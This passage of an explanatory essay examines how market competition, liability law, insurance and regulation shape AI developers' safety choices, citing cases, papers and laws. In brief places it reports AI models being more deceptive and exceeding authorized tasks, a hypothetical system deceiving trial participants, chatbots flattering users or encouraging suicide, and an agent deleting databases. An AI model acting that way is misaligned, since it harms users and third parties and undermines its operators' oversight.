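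One would expect incidents like these if developers were testing powerful models in a hurry, but a company without competitors can also misconfigure a test. To blame rivalry, one would need to know whether staff had skipped checks to meet a deadline, or whether a manager had turned down a request for more time. Several companies had the same kind of accident, but that doesn't show rivalry was the cause, because they might all have been new to testing models this capable rather than rushing.

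In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

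OpenAI gave up a release in the middle of a close race, and the replacement had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. This is the year's best evidence for the optimists. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a release for safety that customers don't value. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a profit-seeking company might well have made the same choice. Politics may also have contributed, since the news came a day before OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

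The accord commits the six companies, which also include Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, audits could reduce the danger by getting developers to do more safety work, but each would still gain as much from going faster. Even if the model's three developers all had to spend a quarter of their computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

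On November 30, Anthropic announced a pause on general releases and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Smaller-scale research would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The difference between six weeks and a few days is plausible because researchers can use the time and the freed chips for other work, and rivals carry on. Gan's model gives a similar result for a developer that slows down for longer. Halving the share of computing that goes into research lengthens the 18-month race by only about four months, partly because the developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

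Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks may be long enough to fix some things. But because the delay is so short, the company's motive is hard to judge. A developer would accept a short delay if it sincerely wanted better security, or if it wanted to impress regulators without giving up much. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The motive would be easier to judge from what Anthropic did if the six weeks ended with the work unfinished and a rival had just released a better model.

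### Promises that depend on rivals

By 2025, some developers' safety rules already allowed for the possibility of a careless rival. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says that the company's adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

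Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a comparable clause in a footnote. In February 2026 the company went further and replaced its promise to hold back any model it couldn't make safe enough. Under the new policy, its commitment to delay depends partly on whether it thinks it is ahead of other developers.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable for criminal misuse but much weaker for accidents. If criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a second developer's filter prevents less harm, because the people it refuses can go elsewhere. But a rival's recklessness does not reduce the danger from a model that escapes its developer's control.

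Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones reduce a careful company's risk of losing ground, so it may be more willing to promise caution. They may also deter a rival from relaxing its safeguards, if it knows others will do the same. But they allow the least careful developer to lower everyone else's standards, much as players in the experiment tended to follow an unsafe move with one of their own. The company that would benefit from relaxing also decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, and it may know little about them. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change helps because outsiders can at least dispute the decision.

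Clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards to match a careless rival are better evidence of its motives than most public statements. A company that expected safety to win customers would have little need for such a clause. The companies that include one evidently expect some safeguards to put them at a competitive disadvantage.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

If no developer wants to slow down alone, developers could agree to slow down together. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to pace the development of frontier models, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. American antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint delay of new models could be treated as such an agreement.

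Good intentions may not be a legal defense for an agreement to limit competition. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

AI companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Fudenberg and Koh note that other critics warn that government intervention to slow development could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

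The critics are right that developers could profit from agreeing to slow down. Leading models quickly lose customers to rivals' newer ones. If all the leading developers agreed to delay their next models by an extra three months, each could sell its current model for longer and put off the cost of training the next. Such an agreement might protect the public, but companies that cared only about money could want it too. Bueno de Mesquita argues more charitably in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so their support need not be purely public-spirited.

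Rivals can also cooperate to avoid safety measures. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case that year. Unless it were narrowly written, an antitrust exemption for AI companies could also cover agreements to delay safety measures.

Askell and colleagues argue that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else. They note that the American nuclear industry's inspection body has a reputation for policing its industry more successfully than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. They suggest that this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. An agreement to share test results or meet a common standard would do less to keep prices up than an agreement on release dates, so it is easier to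 believe that its purpose is safety.

### Customers who left over the Pentagon dispute

Reputation could counteract the race if customers punished a company for seeming less principled than its rival. They had a chance in February 2026, when the US government turned against Anthropic over its limits on military use. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

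The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before. Downloads of Claude rose 51% the same day, and Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps.

These percentages are large, but the numbers they're based on are unknown. If 10,000 people normally delete the ChatGPT app in a day, a 295% increase brings the total to 39,500, which is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and a person who downloads Claude may go on using ChatGPT. The chart ranks apps largely by recent downloads, so a newly popular app can overtake a much larger one that most people already have. Daily figures from one weekend can't show how many of the people who deleted ChatGPT stayed away.

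Even so, OpenAI responded within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added terms against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Many of OpenAI's own employees had also objected, so it is unclear how much of this response was due to customers' complaints.

The episode shows that some customers will act on behalf of third parties, which they rarely seem to do when a bank neglects its money-laundering checks. Doing so was unusually easy in this case because the dispute was widely reported, the two companies appeared to have taken opposite sides, and a good substitute was free. Few people could tell which of two developers had spent longer testing a model for deception. Grok had gained users a month earlier during a scandal with much clearer victims, so public anger doesn't reliably drive customers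 away.

The boycott is also poor evidence about why Anthropic refused. The company could hardly have counted on gaining customers, and it risked losing its government business, which fits its explanation that it acted on principle. Later refusals would be harder to interpret, because this one brought in customers.

### Pressure from staff and investors

Employees can judge a developer's caution better than customers can, because they know what it does and doesn't test. They can also do more damage by leaving. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, the company decided not to renew it. During the 2026 dispute, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over its Pentagon agreement.

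Employees don't always use their power in favor of caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The board had a formal duty to put the company's mission before profit, but it could not survive a staff revolt. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk, though loyalty and doubts about the board's reasons may have mattered just as much.

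Staff at AI companies still seem divided. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, says in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) that companies have invited him to speak to their employees. He described a continuous internal discussion in which people ask, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" So far, these doubts have not stopped them from building new models. Kokotajlo is a critic of the industry and may hear mostly from employees who share his doubts.

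Investors have more reason to favor speed. Mills reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars and would need steadily better models to justify them. Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years. To earn that money back, the leading developers have to outpace one another and keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models.

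A shareholder who plans to hold for decades has good reason to want fewer disasters, but one who plans to sell next year gains from a successful release and will probably have sold before a rare accident happens. Public listing also affects employees, who often receive part of their pay in shares. A researcher who asks for three more months of testing may therefore be asking for something that lowers the value of their own savings.

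## Liability and insurance

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives a company a reason to protect people who never bought its product. Tort law, which covers most injuries between strangers, lets those people sue even though they have no contract with the company. A developer's lawyers may therefore want three more months of testing.

In the earlier example of a $10 million safeguard, omitting it cost the developer $1.5 million when $27 million of the $30 million of harm fell on outsiders. If courts made the developer pay for a third of the outsiders' harm, its total loss would rise to $10.5 million and it would install the safeguard. Paying for only a quarter would bring the total to $8.25 million, which is too little to make the safeguard worth installing. In the version where customers bore most of the harm, lawsuits would not have changed the developer's decision.

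Liability therefore adds most where the victims aren't customers. It does much less about harms that are hard to notice or trace, because a victim has to discover the harm, find out who caused it and prove it. A taxpayer who never hears about a missed deduction won't sue, and a pensioner robbed by someone using a cloned voice may never learn whose software cloned it.

### Do customers need to sue?

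In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that lawsuits by customers add little to the safety of widely sold products. If a popular car or drug hurts people, the press and regulators soon notice, and the maker has reason to fix it before any court rules. Carmakers began fitting electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, before regulators required it, because buyers wanted it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure does not correct some dangers. For example, buyers may not see the point of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, but the risk of being sued might persuade the maker to add one.

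Several studies found no effect of liability on safety. The makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster than before. A study of American road deaths between 1950 and 1988 found no measurable effect either. On average, the two sides also spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

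Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that these studies examine what happened when courts moved from negligence, where the victim has to show that the maker was careless, to liability for any defective product. None examines a world in which injured customers can't sue at all. Lawsuits also produce some of the news stories and official inquiries that Polinsky and Shavell credit with keeping products safe. Markets can also be slow to respond to a defect. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.

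Goldberg and Zipursky also defend the compensation that victims receive. In one example, faulty brakes cause a driver $100,000 of losses, of which insurance covers $30,000. The driver settles for $60,000, pays $20,000 to a lawyer and returns $10,000 to the insurer. The remaining $30,000 is less than half of the uninsured loss, but it could still matter a great deal to someone who can't work.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied that they had never suggested abolishing product liability for all widely sold products, and that whether to abolish it depends on the product. Goldberg and Zipursky make the stronger argument about the studies, but weak evidence doesn't show that liability prevents many accidents.

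The two sides disagree much less about third parties. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a pizzeria loses business if its pizzas poison customers, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are not the company's customers.

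Even for customers, their argument fits AI less well than it fits cars. It relies on informed buyers and active regulators, but users miss many of a chatbot's errors, and Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls the advance regulation of leading AI models "anemic". Bad medical advice from a chatbot resembles the missing lawnmower shield, because users may not know what they lack. The argument applies better to a coding agent that deletes databases, since customers can see the damage and leave.

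### Centerpiece or gap-filler?

Scholars who want AI developers to be liable disagree about how much liability can accomplish. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. They doubted that tort law could deal with the largest harms, that courts could keep up with the technology, or that overconfident developers would respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

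Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that the main problem with advanced AI is that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost, and that liability addresses this directly. Weil favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, a developer that follows established practice is usually safe from a lawsuit, so it gains little by inventing a better precaution. A regulator would also have to write rules in advance for a technology that developers understand better, whereas a jury decides after a particular system has failed, when more is known about its dangers.

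A catastrophe would bankrupt the developer before it could pay the damages, so Weil proposes that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in near-miss cases. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

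compensation = 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

charge for the wider risk = 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation, a ratio of 200 to 1. Courts would probably resist this, as Weil acknowledges. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

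The scheme also depends on near misses that courts can punish. If only one in ten dangerous systems caused a near miss, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Juries could multiply the award by ten, but the larger award might bankrupt the company. Weil concedes that other policies may be necessary if near misses are unlikely.

Weil's case is therefore most convincing for harms that are fairly frequent, easy to trace and small enough to pay for. Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that detailed safety rules for AI might be premature, but argues in the 2026 article that regulation is urgently needed before harm occurs.

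### Proving fault

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. A victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm by doing so. The duty rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a shopper, for instance, the shopper may have no negligence claim against its developer.

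Showing that the developer was careless is also hard, because the evidence is inside the company. Many of the experts who could explain it to a jury used to work for a leading developer, may still own shares in one, or depend on developers for access to their models. Ramakrishnan suggests that an obvious malfunction should be enough to get the case to a jury. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer negligence from that alone. The rule would help least with errors that users struggle to notice, such as a wrong but plausible diagnosis, because these would not count as obvious malfunctions.

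One advantage of making victims prove fault is that their lawyers have to find out what the company did. The parents of Adam Raine allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. If such claims prove true, they give customers and employees information they would not otherwise have. Ramakrishnan cites research in which damage to their reputations deterred companies more than the money they stood to lose in court.

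But fear of litigation can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers, since an internal warning may later become evidence against it. This is especially worrying in AI because regulators and the public depend on developers to discover most risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, but doubts this would fully solve the problem.

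### When a criminal does the harm

In a fraud or a cyberattack, the user chooses to do the harm, and courts are often reluctant to hold the tool's supplier liable. American car dealers, for instance, have no general duty to check that a buyer has a driver's license. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Under strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to pay for the theft, and might respond by limiting what the model teaches all users.

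Weil would address lost benefits of this kind by subsidizing useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer handles a particular request. The developer would still pay if the answer led to harm and gain little if the answer helped someone, and so would still refuse too often. Only a subsidy tied to the specific answer would fix this, and no government could realistically run one.

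Ramakrishnan also rejects the opposite view, held by some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. Under negligence law, a court asks what a reasonable developer would have done. A voice-cloning company that accepts a ticked box as proof of consent would probably struggle to defend that choice. A developer whose chatbot translated a scammer's polite letter would have a much better defense, because the request looked like thousands of honest ones.

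### When the company cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in this situation, because a careful company can avoid paying. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns add the expected damage to the price of each program.

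| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to the firm if it is always liable | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program, but under strict liability a firm that cares only about profit picks the basic one. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the firm can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. But if courts require the comprehensive program, complying costs $200 million, so the firm picks the basic one and risks being held liable. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage both stronger programs, but with these figures it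 encourages only the advanced one.

Liability can even make a company in trouble more reckless. A developer that already expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't pay the full damages for a catastrophe it causes, its rivals should pay the rest. American states already have similar funds for insurance, which charge other insurers to pay a failed insurer's customers. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $200 billion of damage, the others would divide the remaining $150 billion according to how risky each was. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety techniques.

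The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay. Friedman answers that rivals could be made to pay only after the responsible firm had spent all its assets. The firm would still lose as much as it does now, so it would have no new reason to be careless.

A more serious weakness of Friedman's way of dividing the bill is that it would estimate each developer's risk from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly reflect how big the developer is. A developer that spent three more months testing a model would owe the same share as a careless rival of equal size. To charge the careful developer less, someone would have to inspect both, and developers have good commercial reasons to keep rivals out of their laboratories.

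### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private organizations to set safety standards and certify AI developers that meet them. Participation would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

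The bargain would replace an uncertain threat of lawsuits with standards that specialists could update much faster than a legislature could. It might suit a developer whose models help millions of honest programmers and a few hackers, since the developer would know in advance which precautions were enough. But certifiers might compete for business by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies, which were also paid by those they rated, gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

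Under Ball's plan, the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's license, and the developers that certifier had approved would lose their protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid the worst certifiers. But the government would have to identify lenient certifiers before a disaster, which requires much of the expertise that the plan assigns to private organizations. Even if the standards were good, victims of misuse would lose a claim against the developer, which may be the only party with money to compensate them.

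### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes requiring leading AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain from such a requirement, although it did not fund the research.

The requirement would leave out routine accidents. Ideally, the few largest developers would be covered by a single specialized insurer that they own jointly. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by buying cover from an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would still be carrying its own risk. The insurer could inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Unlike a lawsuit, these steps would come before anyone was hurt.

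This insurer would lack the frequent leaks that guided the insurers of Texas oil wells, so it would have to rely on tests and expert judgment, and it might charge a reckless developer too little. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers or settled for box-checking. A single insurer would not have to compete on price, but the developers it was supposed to discipline would own it.

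American nuclear power combines compulsory insurance with a version of Friedman's idea. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private cover, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that cover. Their total liability is limited to about $16 billion. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested the act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that the limit leaves the public with the worst risks and that, unlike with nuclear plants, nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe.

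Without a legal requirement, insurers have so far approached AI cautiously. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers do sell cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning chatbots.

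This cover mostly suits a deployer that wants protection from ordinary mistakes. Insurers worry more about one faulty model causing the same loss at thousands of companies on the same day. Where a policy excludes AI, a large company has more reason to be careful because it will pay for the harm itself, but a small company may be unable to pay.

### Chatbots and deepfakes in court

The main cases so far cover quite different harms.

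| Case | Who was harmed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A customer whom the airline's chatbot misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares | In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement | In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A teenage user who died by suicide | In 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
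| Raine v. OpenAI | A teenage user who died by suicide | His parents sued in August 2025, and seven more suits against OpenAI followed on November 6 |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI | A woman killed by her son, whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged | Her estate sued in December 2025 |
| St. Clair v. X.AI | A woman who says Grok made sexual images of her | She sued in January 2026 |

The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline paid, as other deployers did after the expensive mistakes of 2025. Mark Walters's case against OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove fault. The court found no evidence that the company had been negligent, and the journalist who received the false statement hadn't believed it.

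In Garcia, the judge accepted that product liability law could apply to design flaws in Character.AI's app. This was an important early win for the family because a product can be defective without proof of carelessness. But the case settled before a jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and the settlement doesn't bind other courts. Ramakrishnan notes that no state's courts have clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

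The woman killed by her son wasn't the one using ChatGPT, so OpenAI couldn't lose her as a customer. Her estate still has to connect the chatbot's replies to a killing that another person carried out.

xAI responded to Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit by suing her in Texas. It argued that X's terms of service, which she had accepted as an account holder, required her to bring her case there. Someone who had never joined X would not have accepted those terms. Companies in such cases may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Whether the law covers images made by a company's own AI is disputed.

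Copyright law has cost an AI developer far more than any of these injury claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of about 500,000 books. The authors had a large advantage over most victims of AI, because American copyright law sets a minimum payment for each work and doesn't require owners to prove how much money they lost. A similar minimum could help victims of sexual deepfakes, whose distress is hard to put a dollar value on.

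### Europe's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over faulty software. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software counts as a product, including an AI system that runs in the cloud. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, such as by volunteers, but a company that builds the same code into something it sells can still be liable.

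An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. A developer can remain liable for a defect that appears after the sale, for instance through an update.

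Bystanders as well as buyers can claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes it useful where market pressure is weakest. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a pensioner tricked by a cloned voice into sending money would have to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims prove fault in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

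Bad advice may also fall outside the directive. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column gave wrong advice. The column had said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader had followed it. The new directive likewise excludes information as such, though it treats software as a product. If a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine, judges will have to decide whether to treat the error as a software defect or as wrong information.

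### American proposals

Two bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers in federal court on product liability principles. The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided that the developers publish details of how the models work and where they fail. This resembles Ball's bargain, with publication in place of certification. Such protection makes most sense where the professional can catch the model's errors, but professionals don't always seem to do so, as when lawyers filed invented cases.

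The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or shared the images. It targets users, who are often anonymous and may have little money, so it would put less pressure on the company that supplied the tool.

Several states have expanded liability for AI harms or are considering it. California no longer lets a company defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, and its law on companion chatbots allows people injured by a violation to sue. Michigan legislators have proposed a right to sue, with punitive damages, for minors harmed by such chatbots. A Florida bill would allow damages of up to $10,000 per violation. Damages set by statute would spare a family from putting a dollar value on a child's distress, but the family would still have to find out what the chatbot had been saying.

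## Which public rules fit which harm

Lawsuits come after someone has been hurt, and they need a victim who can prove it. Public rules can apply earlier and can cover harms that nobody would take to court. But a rule that corrects one harm may do nothing about another. Requiring companies to publish a model's error rate, for instance, doesn't help a pensioner robbed by a fraudster who used a cloned voice.

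For each harm, the table lists why the market does not fully correct it, the type of rule that addresses that cause, and an example from current or proposed law.

| Harm | Why the market falls short | Rule that would help | Example and its status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly errors that customers notice | It mostly works, unless customers can't leave | Contract law and easy switching | EU Data Act: in force, with a ban on cloud switching fees from January 12, 2027 |
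| Errors that nobody notices | Customers can't tell which product is better | Testing, disclosure and audits | EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses: EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the start from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Flattery and emotional dependence | Customers like the product | Duties toward minors and design rules | California's SB 243: in force since January 2026 |
| Fraud and sexual deepfakes | The victims aren't the customers | Common minimum safeguards and defenses outside the model | US Take It Down Act: websites have had to remove reported images since May 2026 |
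| Weapons and large cyberattacks | The damage could exceed everything the firm owns | Rules that apply before release | California's SB 53: in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act: takes effect in January 2027 |
| Rushed development | Rivals respond by hurrying | The same rules for all leading developers | FRONTIER Act: a bill in the US House of Representatives |

### Errors that customers can and cannot see

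A business whose coding agent deletes a database knows what went wrong. It needs a contract that a court will enforce and another supplier to move to, and a safety regulator would add little. Governments can help by making it cheaper to switch suppliers. Under the EU's Data Act, cloud companies must help customers move to a competitor, and from January they can't charge for the move. Many firms buy AI through cloud services and should benefit, though they will still have to pay to test the new model.

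Unnoticed errors need more intervention because even expert buyers miss them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. An outside test on new patients can expose a mistake like this, which hospitals can't detect by comparing sales brochures.

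The EU AI Act takes this approach for AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring and lending. Before selling such a system, a company has to test it, document its accuracy and provide for human oversight. These duties are well suited to errors that go unnoticed, since a rejected job applicant will rarely find out that the software misread a résumé. They are also the main part of the act that EU negotiators agreed to postpone, largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

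*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends making AI companies more transparent so that customers and investors can act on what they learn. According to the paper, businesses and governments will be more cautious buyers than consumers, who know less about what they are buying and don't bear all of the harm. The paper also recommends that governments demand safe products when they buy AI. A health ministry could, for example, refuse to buy any model without results from a test that deducts points for wrong answers. Once the developer had paid for the test, hospitals and private buyers could use the results too.

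Procurement works less well for safeguards that a developer can switch on for one customer and off for another. Governments also don't always use their buying power to encourage caution. In the Pentagon dispute of February 2026, the US government penalized Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models.

### Flattery, companions and children

Disclosure does less to reduce harm when people enjoy the product that causes it, so California regulates the design of companion chatbots. Under SB 243, an operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

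The law's duties toward minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, which gives a company some reason not to find out. A child who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night won't see a reminder that appears every three hours. The law also doesn't stop a chatbot from agreeing with everything a teenager tells it.

A rule against flattery would be hard to write because a regulator would have to decide how agreeable a chatbot may be. American courts might also treat such a rule as a restriction on speech. For adults, a disclosure rule is easier to defend. Researchers can already measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, so a law could require developers to publish that figure and let users choose a franker setting. People who still preferred flattery would be making an informed choice.

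### Defenses outside the model

For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses belong outside the AI model. Their example is a phishing attack on a large company. The attacker searches social media for employees who have revealed personal details, has a model write each one a tailored email and then uses whatever passwords they give away. The model has no information about whether the email is for fraud or marketing, because only the attacker's own software connects the steps. A filter inside the model will therefore either block many legitimate requests or let determined attackers through.

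A phishing email written with AI still has to reach its target. An email provider can scan it, a browser can block the fake website, and the company can train its staff. These defenses work regardless of which model wrote the message, even a downloaded one with no safeguards. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on purchases of materials and on screening orders. For cyberattacks, they would have defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do.

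Putting defenses outside the model, as they propose, also lets competition help correct the harm, because it shifts some of the responsibility to firms that can lose the victim's business. A pensioner targeted by a scam is a third party to the developer whose model wrote it, but a customer of the bank and the email provider, and can switch to a competitor if they let too many scams through.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI and jobs but thinks they underestimate the danger. He argues that AI models develop abilities that even their developers don't expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" measures such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such measures would be costly and wouldn't hold for long. Controls on nuclear weapons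 have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Attacks still did damage in the early years of the internet, when teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI could upset the balance again and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly prepared. They concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

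Defenses outside the model take time. A developer can add a filter in weeks, but thousands of hospitals may need years to replace old software, and many can't afford it. Filters on the leading models can give defenders a few months, but that time is useful only if somebody uses it to make repairs. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, includes support for people who maintain critical open-source software, according to the contents list in *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Volunteers write much of that software, and the companies that depend on it often pay them nothing.

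The argument that a model lacks context is also weaker when applied to its developer, which can look at an account's whole history.

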